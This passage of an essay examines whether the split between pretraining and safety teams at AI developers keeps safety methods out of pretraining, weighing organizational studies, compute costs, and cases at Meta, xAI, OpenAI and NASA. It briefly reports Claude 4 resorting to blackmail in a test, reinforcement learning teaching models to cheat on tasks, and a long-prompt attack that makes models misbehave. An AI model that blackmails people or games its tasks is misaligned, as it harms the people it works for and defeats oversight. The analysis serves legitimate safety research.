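| Year of work on B | Chance of adoption | Expected gain from B | Expected gain from A | Total difference so far |
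|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 | 24 | −14 |
| 2 | 30% | 15 | 24 | −23 |
| 3 | 40% | 20 | 24 | −27 |
| 4 | 50% | 25 | 24 | −26 |
| 5 | 60% | 30 | 24 | −20 |

From then on B gains 6 points a year on A, so a team that started with B would come out ahead in the ninth year. Few teams in AI plan that far ahead. A team that looks ahead two or three years would choose A every time, and B would stay at 20%. An observer would see safety staff choosing post-training freely and for good reasons. Shah described his own team in roughly this way, so his account can't settle the question.

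Some researchers consider whether developers will adopt their methods. OpenAI's researchers chose midtraining partly for this reason, though they acknowledged that changes earlier in training might be more effective. Geodesic Research looks for simple methods that it can package and hand to developers, and it designs experiments to be persuasive enough that a developer would study the methods in-house.

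Evidence is also scarce. O'Brien and his colleagues had only enough computing power to use simple models in their work on alignment pretraining, and a commercial pretraining team could reasonably reply that it can learn little about its own models from the results. Only a group with much more computing power can answer that objection, and the developers themselves have the most. OpenAI ran such a test on a model about the size of its o4-mini, but it tested midtraining and did not change the main pretraining run.

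The example leaves out that a company can use both methods, that a team can divide its time, and that A and B may remove some of the same failures. Tice and colleagues' finding that midtraining captures most of the benefit also suggests midtraining as a third option, with most of B's effect and a better chance of adoption.

The bigger gap is that the example gives no reason for B's 20% chance. If large runs are fragile and B is risky, 20% may be right, and a company that raised it to 60% would damage some of its models. If the chance is low because the pretraining team gets too little credit for safety, the company could raise it by changing how it judges the team. The argument that divided ownership keeps safety methods from being tried depends on this second explanation accounting for much of the low figure.

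### Studies of other organizations

Nobody seems to have studied pretraining and safety teams directly, so the case draws on research on other kinds of organization. The oldest source is *How do committees invent?* (1968), in which the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organizations produce designs that copy their own communication structures. One of his corollaries, closer to the present question, is that for any way of organizing a design team, there are designs the team can't effectively pursue "because the necessary communication paths do not exist".

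Conway argued for his idea without testing it on a sample. He recalls that the *Harvard Business Review* rejected his article because he had not proved his thesis. The trade magazine *Datamation* published it instead. Researchers later tested the idea on software. According to Softpanorama's *Conway Law*, a team at Harvard Business School found significant differences in modularity, consistent with the view that distributed teams build more modular products. Wikipedia's *Conway's law* also lists supportive case studies by researchers working with Microsoft and at Tampere University of Technology in Finland.

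Different people can write separate parts of a program, but every stage of training changes the same parameters. The closest equivalent to a boundary between parts is the handoff of a checkpoint from one team to another. Applied to that handoff, Conway's law predicts that safety staff will design methods that start from the checkpoint they receive, and most of them do. But a checkpoint is also a technically convenient place to start. And the large developers have, at least on paper, the communication paths that Conway thought necessary. OpenAI has a safety team for pretraining, and Shah can take an objection to a manager who co-leads Gemini's post-training.

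*Revisiting Conway's Law* (Bellotti, 2020) offers a reading of the law that fits AI developers better. After more than six years of helping engineering organizations modernize their technology, Bellotti concluded that the law has more to do with the incentives an organization creates than with its reporting structure. On her reading, new reporting lines would achieve little without new measures of success. Her evidence is professional experience, so it is better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

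*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of how incentives affect this kind of work. In late 2019, the researchers interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations whose jobs touched on responsible AI, mainly fairness and accountability in products. They recruited participants through referrals from earlier ones and excluded people who did only research. Most participants described organizations that acted only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity. One recalled that the response to new concerns was "Whose job is this?"

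Most of those interviewed also lacked measures that captured the value of their work. People in product teams had to express it in clicks, new users or lost customers, and short deadlines discouraged measuring long-term effects. A majority saw a mismatch between the incentives of individuals, teams and the organization.

The finding about measures probably applies to pretraining too, where scores are just as prominent and safety benefits are just as hard to express in them. The finding about unclear roles applies less well. Of the 26 people, 14 worked on the problem alone and 11 were volunteering time outside their official jobs, whereas the largest AI developers now employ whole teams for safety. Those teams are clearly responsible for safety in general, though it may be less clear who is responsible for making the pretraining data safe.

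Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups recommended giving people at many levels the power to veto an AI system. The attendees came because the subject interested them, and they were discussing an imagined company, so their recommendation shows what such people want but is not evidence that companies with vetoes build safer systems.

Data work may suffer from low status as well as poor measures. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, a 2021 study by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google, takes its title from one of the 53 practitioners they interviewed in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. The practitioners were building AI for high-stakes uses such as health care. Nearly all had seen data problems cause trouble later in a project, and the researchers blamed this partly on a culture that undervalued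 the people who collect and check data. This finding applies poorly to frontier developers, which guard their data mixtures closely and assign skilled staff to them. Data work there probably has high status when it improves capability. The study doesn't show whether filtering for safety earns the same respect.

*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) describes the closest parallel to the split between pretraining and safety. Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people with AI expertise from universities, open-source projects and companies of all sizes, on four continents. Participants generally accepted that AI could do harm but thought preventing it was someone else's job, nearly always someone outside their immediate team. They also believed people had more control over harm the closer they worked to a specific use.

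One engineer, for example, assembled machine translation demonstrations from existing components. He knew the translations could be biased, but he expected the next engineer to understand the problem and thought the client who deployed the system was ultimately responsible. Widder and Nafus attribute such views largely to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that nobody has to understand the whole. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they add that modularity makes it harder to discover problems further up the supply chain, such as bias in a dataset. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's later literature review, also names modularity and a lack of power to act among four common barriers, though such a review partly restates the studies it covers.

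Pretraining is the first stage of development and the furthest from any particular use. If its engineers think as Widder and Nafus's participants did, they will sincerely believe that dangerous behavior is a matter for post-training. But Widder and Nafus were mainly interested in engineers outside the largest integrated companies, who often never meet the people using their work. A pretraining engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI works for the same company as the people who find the model's failures, and can ask them what went wrong.

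## The case that safety work belongs after pretraining for technical reasons

On the opposing view, even a person who ran every stage of training at a developer and cared about safety above all else would assign most safety researchers to post-training, evaluation and release, because their work prevents more harm there. If so, the large developers have separate teams because of the nature of the work, and merging them would change little.

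Nick Joseph, whose team ran pretraining at Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that this stage had often taken about 99% of the computing power. That share has probably fallen because developers now spend more on reinforcement learning, but researchers can still repeat the later stages far more often than pretraining.

### Speed of iteration

In the same interview, Joseph said that people and time limited Anthropic's progress more than computing power or data did. A researcher would have an idea, build it into the code, and run a cheap test followed by a more expensive one. This process took about a day for simple ideas and months for complicated ones. Extra staff couldn't always speed it up, because the design of each experiment often depended on the previous result.

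Short experiments have a large advantage under those conditions. As a hypothetical example, suppose a post-training experiment takes three days, a full pretraining run takes three months, and each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a useful safety improvement. In a year, a researcher could run about 120 post-training experiments and expect six improvements. The same year would allow four pretraining runs and an average of 0.2 improvements, so each pretraining improvement would have to be worth 30 times as much to justify the time.

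The comparison is less lopsided for small models, which a team can pretrain in days. Joseph also seems to see a case for working on alignment during pretraining. According to Summify's *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future*, a summary of his 2025 interview with the startup investor Y Combinator, post-training methods improve quickly, but building alignment into pretraining could make the alignment more robust.

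### The cost of a trial

A common estimate of the computing needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each. If a model uses only some of its parameters on each token, N counts only those.

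Training a model with 6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²² operations. A high-end AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the run takes about 12,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip). At $2 an hour that costs $25,000, and 256 chips would finish in about two days. Training the same model on 340 million tokens, as a researcher might in a later-stage experiment, takes 8.5 GPU-hours and costs $17, about 1/1,470 as much.

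The table applies the same formula and prices to other runs. Commercial developers don't publish the figures for their largest models, so the flagship model in the last row is invented. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* gives 5 trillion to more than 50 trillion tokens as a common range, so 30 trillion is a reasonable guess for the flagship.

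| Run | Parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short later-stage experiment | 6 billion | 340 million | 8.5 | $17 |
| Small pretraining trial | 6 billion | 500 billion | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| One model from *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 15,800 | $32,000 |
| Olmo 3 midtraining | 32 billion | 100 billion | 13,300 | $27,000 |
| Olmo 3 pretraining | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 733,000 | $1.5 million |
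| Invented flagship | 300 billion | 30 trillion | 37.5 million | $75 million |

Real runs cost more than the formula suggests. Olmo 3's 45 days on 1,024 chips come to about 1.1 million GPU-hours, 50% more than the formula gives. A useful trial also needs several runs. Comparing three filter strengths with an unfiltered baseline, and training each version twice to measure chance variation, would require eight models. Training all eight would cost $136 for the short experiment, $200,000 for the small pretraining trial and $600 million for the flagship.

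A large developer can easily afford $200,000, and small pretraining trials do happen. *Deep Ignorance* reports on several models trained from scratch without a large developer's budget, and Anthropic has pretrained pairs of models, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data.

A flagship trial would also tie up scarce chips. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* reports that Anthropic divides its computing power between developing models, speeding up its own work and serving customers. A second flagship run, trained only for comparison, would take chips from all three for weeks. In *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future* (2025), Joseph said that people don't realize how "chip-limited" AI research is, and that the Claude 4 models then in use were the company's "first shot". A company that lacks the chips for a second attempt at its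 main product is unlikely to set them aside for a safety comparison.

### Tracing an effect to its cause

In post-training, a researcher can copy a checkpoint, train one copy with a new safety dataset and the other without it, and attribute the difference to the dataset. The effects of pretraining data are harder to isolate because midtraining, training on example conversations and reinforcement learning can each hide or strengthen them before anyone sees them in an assistant.

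Even specialists in large-scale training find clean comparisons difficult. Ted Moskovitz leads Anthropic's Science of Scaling team, which studies how to turn computing power into more capable models. In Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, he says "running a controlled experiment is hard" because too many variables change at once.

Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team investigated which training stages gave Gemini its safety properties. The researchers took a version of Gemini that had completed only pretraining and trained it on the usual example conversations. They concluded that most properties relevant to safety seem to come from the combination of those two stages and not from reinforcement learning. The result surprised them, and they warned that it might not apply to other models or to future versions of Gemini. An experiment like this takes little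 compute because it reuses an existing base model, but for the same reason it can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the example conversations. The team would need a second base model, pretrained on different data, to separate the two.

A problem can also originate in both pretraining and later training. When Anthropic investigated why Claude 4 resorted to blackmail in a test scenario, it considered whether its training on conduct had accidentally encouraged blackmail, whether some other part of training had generalized badly, and whether gaps in safety training had let the model fall back on tendencies from pretraining. Anthropic now thinks the gaps were largely responsible. It could change the pretraining data or fill the gaps with later training. Later training is much quicker to test, which is reason enough to try it first, whoever controls the pretraining data.

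Better tools could weaken this argument. In 2024 Joseph singled out Anthropic's work on influence functions, a method for estimating which training documents contributed to a particular behavior. If those estimates become reliable for large models, a developer could trace a failure to the pretraining data behind it without training a second model.

### Reversibility and new threats

If a change in post-training makes a model worse, the developer can return to the previous checkpoint. A pretraining filter that removes too much text about chemistry is harder to correct. The developer can add the missing text in further training, but it first has to notice what the model lacks, perhaps from scientists' complaints.

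Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) draw the opposite conclusion from the fact that pretraining is hard to undo. They argue that later safety training is brittle because unsafe patterns are hard to remove once a model has learned them, and they propose building safety into the data from the start. They trained a classifier on 10,000 labeled examples and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. If they are right, this difficulty is a reason for safety staff to get involved before pretraining begins.

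Anyone else with a copy of the parameters can reverse later safety training too. Joseph told 80,000 Hours that "you can fine-tune away any of the safety training". Reversibility is therefore mainly an advantage for developers that keep their parameters secret and secure.

The argument from new threats is stronger. Joseph explained that under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company adopts its most expensive precautions when tests show that a model is close to being dangerous. If he expected such models in two years and they took ten, Anthropic would not have paid for the precautions in the meantime. A pretraining filter fits this policy badly because the developer has to choose it before there is a model to test.

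Some threats also depend on abilities that earlier models lacked. One of Anthropic's safety teams found that it could make a model misbehave by filling a very long prompt with examples. Joseph pointed out that the team could only test this once models accepted such long prompts. A company can update an output classifier when somebody discovers a new attack, which is one reason Jerry Wei of Anthropic gave for preferring classifiers to a weapons-data filter. The company can't update the filter for a model that has finished pretraining.

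This matters less for dangers that developers already know about. Much of the chemistry behind chemical weapons is decades old, so a developer can decide what to filter long before it knows how capable the next model will be. New attacks may get around a model's refusals, but they can't extract knowledge the model never acquired and can't find or work out.

### Behavior that only a finished model shows

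A base model given a request for help with a crime may help, add more questions or turn the request into a news story. None of these responses reliably shows what the model would do as an assistant. To study how a pretraining change affects an agent, researchers have to post-train each version of the base model and then test it on long tasks.

The problem is worse because the pretraining trials that researchers can afford use small models, which reveal little about some of the behavior that most worries them. A $25,000 trial can show whether a filter removed dangerous knowledge, because a multiple-choice test can measure that. But a model with 6 billion parameters is unlikely to complete a day-long software project at all, so the trial can't show whether different data would make an agent less willing to deceive its user during one.

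Summify says Joseph wants an evaluation to measure something that matters, have little noise and run quickly. Loss has the last two qualities. A test of an agent's conduct over a long task may measure what matters, but it is slow and its results can vary a good deal between attempts.

Some safety tests can be run before a model is finished. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities partway through training, and Joseph said that many people from its capabilities teams worked hard on those tests. He also told 80,000 Hours that safety research will be best targeted in the last year before AGI, when researchers can study systems close to the ones they fear. But he added that some work has to start earlier because its steps must be done in order. Research on pretraining data is probably an example, since its results can only affect models that a company has not yet started to train.

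### Meta's decision on Llama 2

Meta gave technical reasons for filtering its pretraining data lightly when it released Llama 2, a family of open-weight models, in 2023. It left out certain sites with a lot of personal information about private individuals but did not remove toxic text. When Meta ran a classifier on a sample of the English-language data, about 0.2% of documents scored as more likely toxic than not.

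Meta avoided aggressively filtering its pretraining data because it wanted the base models to be useful for many tasks, including detecting hate speech, which is harder for a model that has rarely seen any. It also worried that aggressive filters would accidentally remove text about some demographic groups. Finally, Meta had observed that models pretrained on less heavily filtered data needed fewer examples in later safety training, so filtering intended to improve safety could make that training harder.

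Meta speculated that its light filtering might explain why Llama 2 did no better than other models on a test of how often a model generates toxic text. The 7-billion-parameter base model did so 21% of the time, compared with 15% for Falcon, a rival of the same size. Meta relied on post-training to correct the problem in its own chat models and advised others to do the same before using the base models. But it had published the parameters, so it couldn't make anyone follow that advice.

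Pretraining took 3.3 million GPU-hours, according to lecture slides from the ELLIS Summer School (2023). Checking the decision at full size would have meant pretraining the whole model family again on filtered data, which would have taken about as many GPU-hours.

Meta later changed its approach. It filtered unsafe content out of the pretraining data for a more recent Llama model, according to *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025), which studied that model. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes blocklists, keyword matching and similar simple rules as one of the most widely adopted ways to remove undesirable content before training, and mentions one blocklist of 4.6 million web addresses for spam and adult sites.

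Pretraining teams will evidently filter for unwanted content when a filter takes few resources and does little harm to the model. This is weak evidence about whether they would adopt measures whose only benefit is safety, because removing spam also improves the training text. Meta's reasons also don't rule out an organizational influence, since a company explaining its model to other researchers would be unlikely to mention that one team had refused another's request.

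### From small trials to large runs

The low cost of later-stage experiments explains why safety research starts there, but not what happens to a pretraining method after it works in a small trial. Capability researchers pay the same prices, and they test new architectures and data mixtures in smaller experiments, without a full-size trial, before using them in a flagship run. A promising safety method could be tested the same way, first in a $25,000 trial and then in one at Olmo 3's size, before being used in the next flagship.

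Defenders of the technical view can reasonably reply that small trials are a less reliable guide to safety methods than to model architectures. Loss falls predictably as developers add computing power, and according to the summary published with *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future*, this holds over more than 11 orders of magnitude. A team can therefore use small models to estimate how an architecture will affect the loss of a large one. Researchers have no comparably well-tested law for honesty or for willingness to cause harm.

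But companies could pay for the research that might produce such a law. Suppose a team trained models of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, once on filtered data and once on unfiltered data. By the formula above, all ten runs would take about 2 × 10²² operations and cost about $28,000. The team might then learn how a filter's effect on knowledge changes with model size. A similar study of agents would need much larger models, so cost is a more convincing objection there.

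Someone also has to decide which results to try in larger runs. Moskovitz told Air Street Press that his team asks whether the answer to an interesting question might be "ultimately less useful to making Claude smarter". Experiments that pass this test go to the people who decide on the big training runs. The test is sensible for a scaling team, and Anthropic may have another route for safety results. Without one, a change that made a model safer but no smarter in a small trial would not be tried in a larger run. According to Wiblin's summary of their interview, Shah thinks getting safety work adopted is a bigger challenge than deciding what to do.

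Team structures can also outlast the technical reasons for them. Joseph has noticed that researchers neglect an area when its tools are bad and its experiments are slow, and that better tools can bring them back. A company that placed its safety staff in post-training for good technical reasons will have built its safety datasets, tests and tools there. If pretraining trials later become cheaper, the next project will still be easier in post-training, because nobody has built the equivalent tools for pretraining. A manager could correct this by funding those tools, but would first have to notice that the original reason for the arrangement had weakened.

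Staff can work across the pretraining and safety teams when a company needs them to. Before Anthropic launched Claude 3 Opus, Joseph's team had no capacity for a research project that he considered critical. At a staff retreat, he asked Ethan Perez, one of the company's safety leads, for help, and Perez and most of his team worked on the project for the next two weeks. Joseph told the story to show that the safety team wanted Anthropic's models to stay at the frontier. He didn't give an example of his own team pausing a pretraining project for two weeks to test a safety method.

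## Whether safety staff should be a separate group at all

A company might not need a separate safety group if its staff can move between teams when required. Elon Musk took that view in February 2026, when he defended the lack of a safety team at xAI, maker of the Grok chatbot, by saying that safety was everyone's job. Supporters of an independent group reply that people whose success depends on a training run are poor judges of its risks. A compromise would place safety researchers inside the pretraining team and have someone outside it check their work.

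### Dissolving the safety department

Musk was responding on X to quotations from *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?*, a report in The Verge (Field, 2026). Field had interviewed two anonymous former employees after half of xAI's 12 cofounders had left. One said that xAI had let its safety team go and that almost no review of its models remained beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. The other said that engineers put their changes straight into production, and that for a long time nobody reviewed them. Musk had also published a new organization chart, which didn't show a safety team. Its four areas were the main Grok model and voice, coding, images and video, and a project to emulate entire companies.

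Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety" at xAI, and that this was better than a "fake department with no power" that existed to calm outsiders. He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams and make the safest car and the safest rocket.

Part of this argument is sound. A safety department without authority can reassure the public without changing anything, and other employees may leave safety to that department, much as Widder and Nafus's interviewees left it to other teams. Pretraining engineers might take more care over their data if they knew that nobody else would fix the problems it caused.

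Musk's examples don't support his conclusion, though. SpaceX has flight safety and mission assurance teams, and NASA had to certify its Dragon capsule before regular flights with astronauts. Tesla answers to a regulator that can order recalls. Outside bodies can therefore stop both companies, whereas xAI could release Grok without anyone else's approval.

Telling everyone that safety is their job also has little effect if the company rewards something else. Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin report in the Washington Post investigation *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* that Musk promoted "user active seconds", a measure of how long people spend talking to Grok, in meeting after meeting. Safety teams at X, part of the same group of companies, also had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact with their concerns. A safety department would at least have given them a team to contact.

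It is hard to say how much harm xAI's lack of a safety department did. Siddiqui and colleagues report that its AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals, and that three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behavior announced their departures in early December. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days from December 29. The departures may have made this worse, but xAI had been preparing staff to work with sexual material since the spring, when all three still worked there. The company began recruiting for its safety team after the scandal, so it may not have meant to go without a safety department permanently.

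Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges in a lawsuit that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety (Bloomberg Government, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). Kang's *xAI Safety* (2026) reports that a former xAI engineer testified at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026 about his dismissal and the risks from Grok. This engineer may well be Kim, in which case the testimony adds little independent support.

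Much else was changing at xAI. SpaceX had just acquired it, and by March Musk was rebuilding it from the ground up, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*. Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, reports that Jimmy Ba, one of the cofounders who left in February, had led both research and safety, so xAI had already formally joined the two under one leader. Ba's authority was probably limited, however, since Field was told that many decisions about what to release were made in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The case is better evidence of what happens when a chief executive doesn't want restrictions than when a company closes a department. It also provides no evidence about who chose Grok's pretraining data.

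### The Columbia precedent

The argument for an independent group doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Test results are often ambiguous, and somebody has to decide whether an odd result deserves another week of work. Someone who will be blamed for a delay is more likely to decide that it doesn't.

NASA learned this from the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit its left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue their requests. The shuttle broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

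In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as well as the foam. Foam had come off on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. They were also trying to meet a February 2004 deadline for the International Space Station. Worried engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA usually required proof that it was safe.

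NASA's existing safety staff relied on the shuttle program for their resources and couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Only the authority could waive a requirement. It would be funded directly by NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or program cost.

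Some of this applies well to a training run. Developers have launch dates and expensive chips that they don't want to leave idle. If the last model caused no disaster, they can easily assume that a similar data mixture is safe. The burden of proof is probably misplaced too, because a safety researcher who wants to remove some text has to show that it does harm, while nobody has to show that the existing mixture is harmless. And if a checkpoint behaves strangely halfway through a run, the people who decide whether that matters may be the same people who would have to explain a delay.

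The analogy is weaker on requirements. NASA's original specifications did not allow the tank to shed foam, so every flight that lost some violated a written rule that an independent authority could have refused to waive. None of the large developers seems to have published a comparable rule for pretraining data. A developer could limit the amount of text about making pathogens, for example, but researchers don't know what the limit should be.

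Investigators could also settle the dispute about foam with a physical test. They fired a piece at a wing panel and made a hole about 16 inches across. No test of a data mixture is as quick or as conclusive.

The timing also differs. A shuttle crew is committed within minutes of launch, whereas a developer can pause a pretraining run, test a checkpoint, and add other safeguards before any customer uses the model. An authority like the one the board wanted would therefore fit better at release than at pretraining. It would also be harder to staff for pretraining, because most people who know how to do frontier-scale pretraining work on the teams it would be checking, whereas NASA had many engineers outside the shuttle program.

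### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI's Superalignment team depended on others for its resources, a weakness it shared with NASA's safety staff. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised it, over those four years, 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

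OpenAI's promise of 20% of the chips it had secured by mid-2023 was smaller than it sounds. Suppose it had secured 100,000 chips by then and doubled its stock every year. A fixed 20,000 chips would be 20% of the total at first, 10% after one year, and 2.5% after three. If OpenAI meant instead to spread the 20% over four years, the safety team would have had only 5% of the 2023 amount each year.

In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI's Superalignment team had never come close to getting its promised share of computing power and that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work more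 deeply into its research.

More AGI safety researchers had left OpenAI by August. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had already resigned, told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for all of them but suspected they shared his view that the company was fairly close to AGI and not ready for the consequences.

Superalignment was separate only on the organization chart, so its history doesn't prove that separate departments don't work. Other people controlled its computing power, and it had no recognized authority over how OpenAI trained its main models. The team also didn't work mainly on pretraining. In its best-known experiment, published in December 2023, it trained GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model to see whether a weak supervisor could bring out a strong model's abilities. That method starts from an existing base model. With full funding, the team might have produced more such research and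 still had no influence on the pretraining data mixture.

Integration also has risks. Fortune points out that researchers mainly concerned with future AGI developed some of the most effective ways of controlling existing language models. A company that assigns all its safety staff to work on its next product may get fewer such methods. But those methods only became useful to customers because product teams adopted them, and close contact between researchers and product teams presumably helped.

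OpenAI's later changes fit its stated aim of integration, but they suggest that progress was slow. When it put Mia Glaese in charge of research and safety in July 2026, two years after dissolving its Superalignment team, its chief research officer still thought safety staff needed to be involved in decisions earlier.

### Researchers inside the pretraining team

A safety researcher who works inside the pretraining team can do things that are difficult from outside. When the team trains small models to compare data mixtures, the researcher can suggest adding a safety test to the score. They will also see checkpoints as the run produces them, hear about schedule changes before the mixture is final, and gain the experience with large runs that many safety researchers lack.

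A safety researcher who works within a pretraining team may gradually adopt the team's priorities. Their manager is responsible for finishing the training run on time and may also decide on their promotion. After a year of watching colleagues solve difficult problems under pressure, they may be reluctant to ask for a delay. This could happen even in a team that welcomes safety work.

An outside check could limit that danger, but only if the reviewers have enough information and computing power to reach their own conclusions. Suppose the pretraining team reports that a filter lowered science scores by two points and should be removed. A reviewer with access to the data and enough computing power for small training runs can repeat the comparison and test whether a narrower filter avoids the loss. The reviewer also needs a way to take a disagreement to someone above both groups.

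Companies already have parts of this arrangement. OpenAI has a Pretraining Safety team, and at Google DeepMind, Anca Dragan co-leads post-training while Rohin Shah's team advises it from outside. No large developer has described the complete arrangement for pretraining, so there is no direct evidence of how well it would work. It would also require a lot of staff, because both sides would need pretraining expertise.

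### Responsibility under the EU Code of Practice

European regulators have adopted a similar compromise in guidance for the most advanced models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can meet their safety obligations under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, calls its safety and security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models.

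The Code is voluntary, and developers can comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying rules since August 2, 2026. It lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

Signatories to the Code have to define who is responsible for systemic risks, the large-scale risks that the most advanced models create. The Code describes one way of dividing the work, and a company that uses that division is presumed to have met this requirement.

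| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Managing the risks themselves | Executives who run the work that creates them, such as the head of research |
| Supporting and monitoring that management, including risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or product development |
| Giving the board assurance that the process is adequate | An internal audit chief or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

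Under this arrangement, the head of research can't leave safety to a separate department, which is close to what Musk says he wants. But the arrangement also requires an executive with no stake in the research to monitor the work, which Musk's statement didn't include. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared developers' safety frameworks and found that xAI's August 2025 version assigned owners to individual risks but named no internal body to monitor or oversee risk management. xAI may have changed its framework since then, and it can divide responsibilities differently if it can show that its arrangement is suitable.

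The same rule could matter at OpenAI, where Glaese is in charge of both research and safety. Under the Code's model arrangement, an executive with both roles could manage risks but could not also be the executive who monitors how well the company manages them. OpenAI may have given the monitoring job to someone else.

Signatories must also give the people responsible for risk appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. This requirement is relevant to the Superalignment dispute, but the Code doesn't set a percentage, and a team studying future superintelligence might not count as managing risks from the company's own models. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture include incentives and enough independence for staff to assess risks without bias.

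The Code places few requirements on how developers handle training data. Samwald and colleagues list filtering and cleaning training data first among possible safety mitigations, but a developer may choose others. Reviewing training data for signs of tampering is also only an example of how to gather information about a risk. The reporting duties are firmer, and a developer must give the EU's AI Office a high-level description of its training data and describe every safety mitigation it used, including each one's limitations. A developer that didn't filter its data doesn't have to justify that choice separately if it can justify the model's overall risk.

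The Code also does not specify who must approve a data mixture. The closest rule is that executives should delegate responsibility for risks to the managers of particular research areas. A company could apply this rule by making its head of pretraining formally responsible for risks arising from the data as well as for the model's performance. This would address the incentive problem more directly than moving a safety team to another part of the company, if the company took that responsibility seriously when evaluating the person's work.

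### Stopping a release and changing the data

The power to stop a release and the power to change a data mixture can belong to different people, though arguments about whether safety staff need more power often treat the two as one. Nearly all the published rules concern release. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of the rules as they stood in 2025, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer make the release decision before it goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, an advisory group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee can reverse the leaders' decision. None of the arrangements in the comparison gives a safety group authority over the data mixture.

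The table below combines those rules with inferences about who handles the data from day to day.

| | Can change the data mixture | Cannot directly change the data mixture |
|---|---|---|
| **Can stop a release** | Chief executives, probably | OpenAI's board safety committee |
| **Cannot stop a release** | Pretraining teams, probably | Advisory safety teams, such as Shah's |

A veto over release does little to change pretraining data. For example, reviewers might find that a finished model contains too much information about making a pathogen. The company could add an output classifier in three weeks or train a new model on filtered data in four months. If either would reduce the risk enough, it will choose the classifier. The reviewers will have used their veto successfully, but the company may still train its next model on the same documents.

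Authority over data has the opposite limitation. Someone who controls the pretraining mixture can remove text about weapons, but can't block the release if the finished model finds the same information through a search engine. Reinforcement learning may also teach the model to cheat on its tasks, whatever was in the pretraining data.

xAI provides an example of a data decision that a release review could easily miss. According to Siddiqui and colleagues, it originally advised people on several teams to skip sexual and other sensitive material when reviewing content, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that practice had changed, and one person working on the image generator was told it was fine to label AI-generated nudes. This was a decision about material for later training, not about the pretraining mixture. Still, it changed what Grok could learn, and reviewers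 who saw only finished models would have found out from the results.

A company could bring the two powers closer together by deciding earlier whether to stop. Under the Code, signatories must judge the risk acceptable before they proceed with development, as well as before release. They must also estimate when they will have a model that reaches a higher level of risk than any they have built, and choose points during development for lighter tests. A company could place one of those points just before it fixes the data mixture. The people deciding whether to proceed could then make their approval depend on a filter, using the forecast, small trials and tests of the previous model as evidence. This would partly answer the objection that developers have to choose a filter before they have a model to test. But the Code lets each company choose these points, so a signatory can put them all after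 the data decision.

Even at that point, a veto is a crude way to influence a mixture with dozens of sources and topics. A safety group that had to approve every weight in the mixture would slow the work and need to know almost as much about the data as the pretraining team. Safety staff could more easily use a narrower power, such as the right to require a filter for a particular subject or a safety test in the small-model trials, and leave the other choices to the pretraining team.

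## Whether pretraining changes make models safer than later training can

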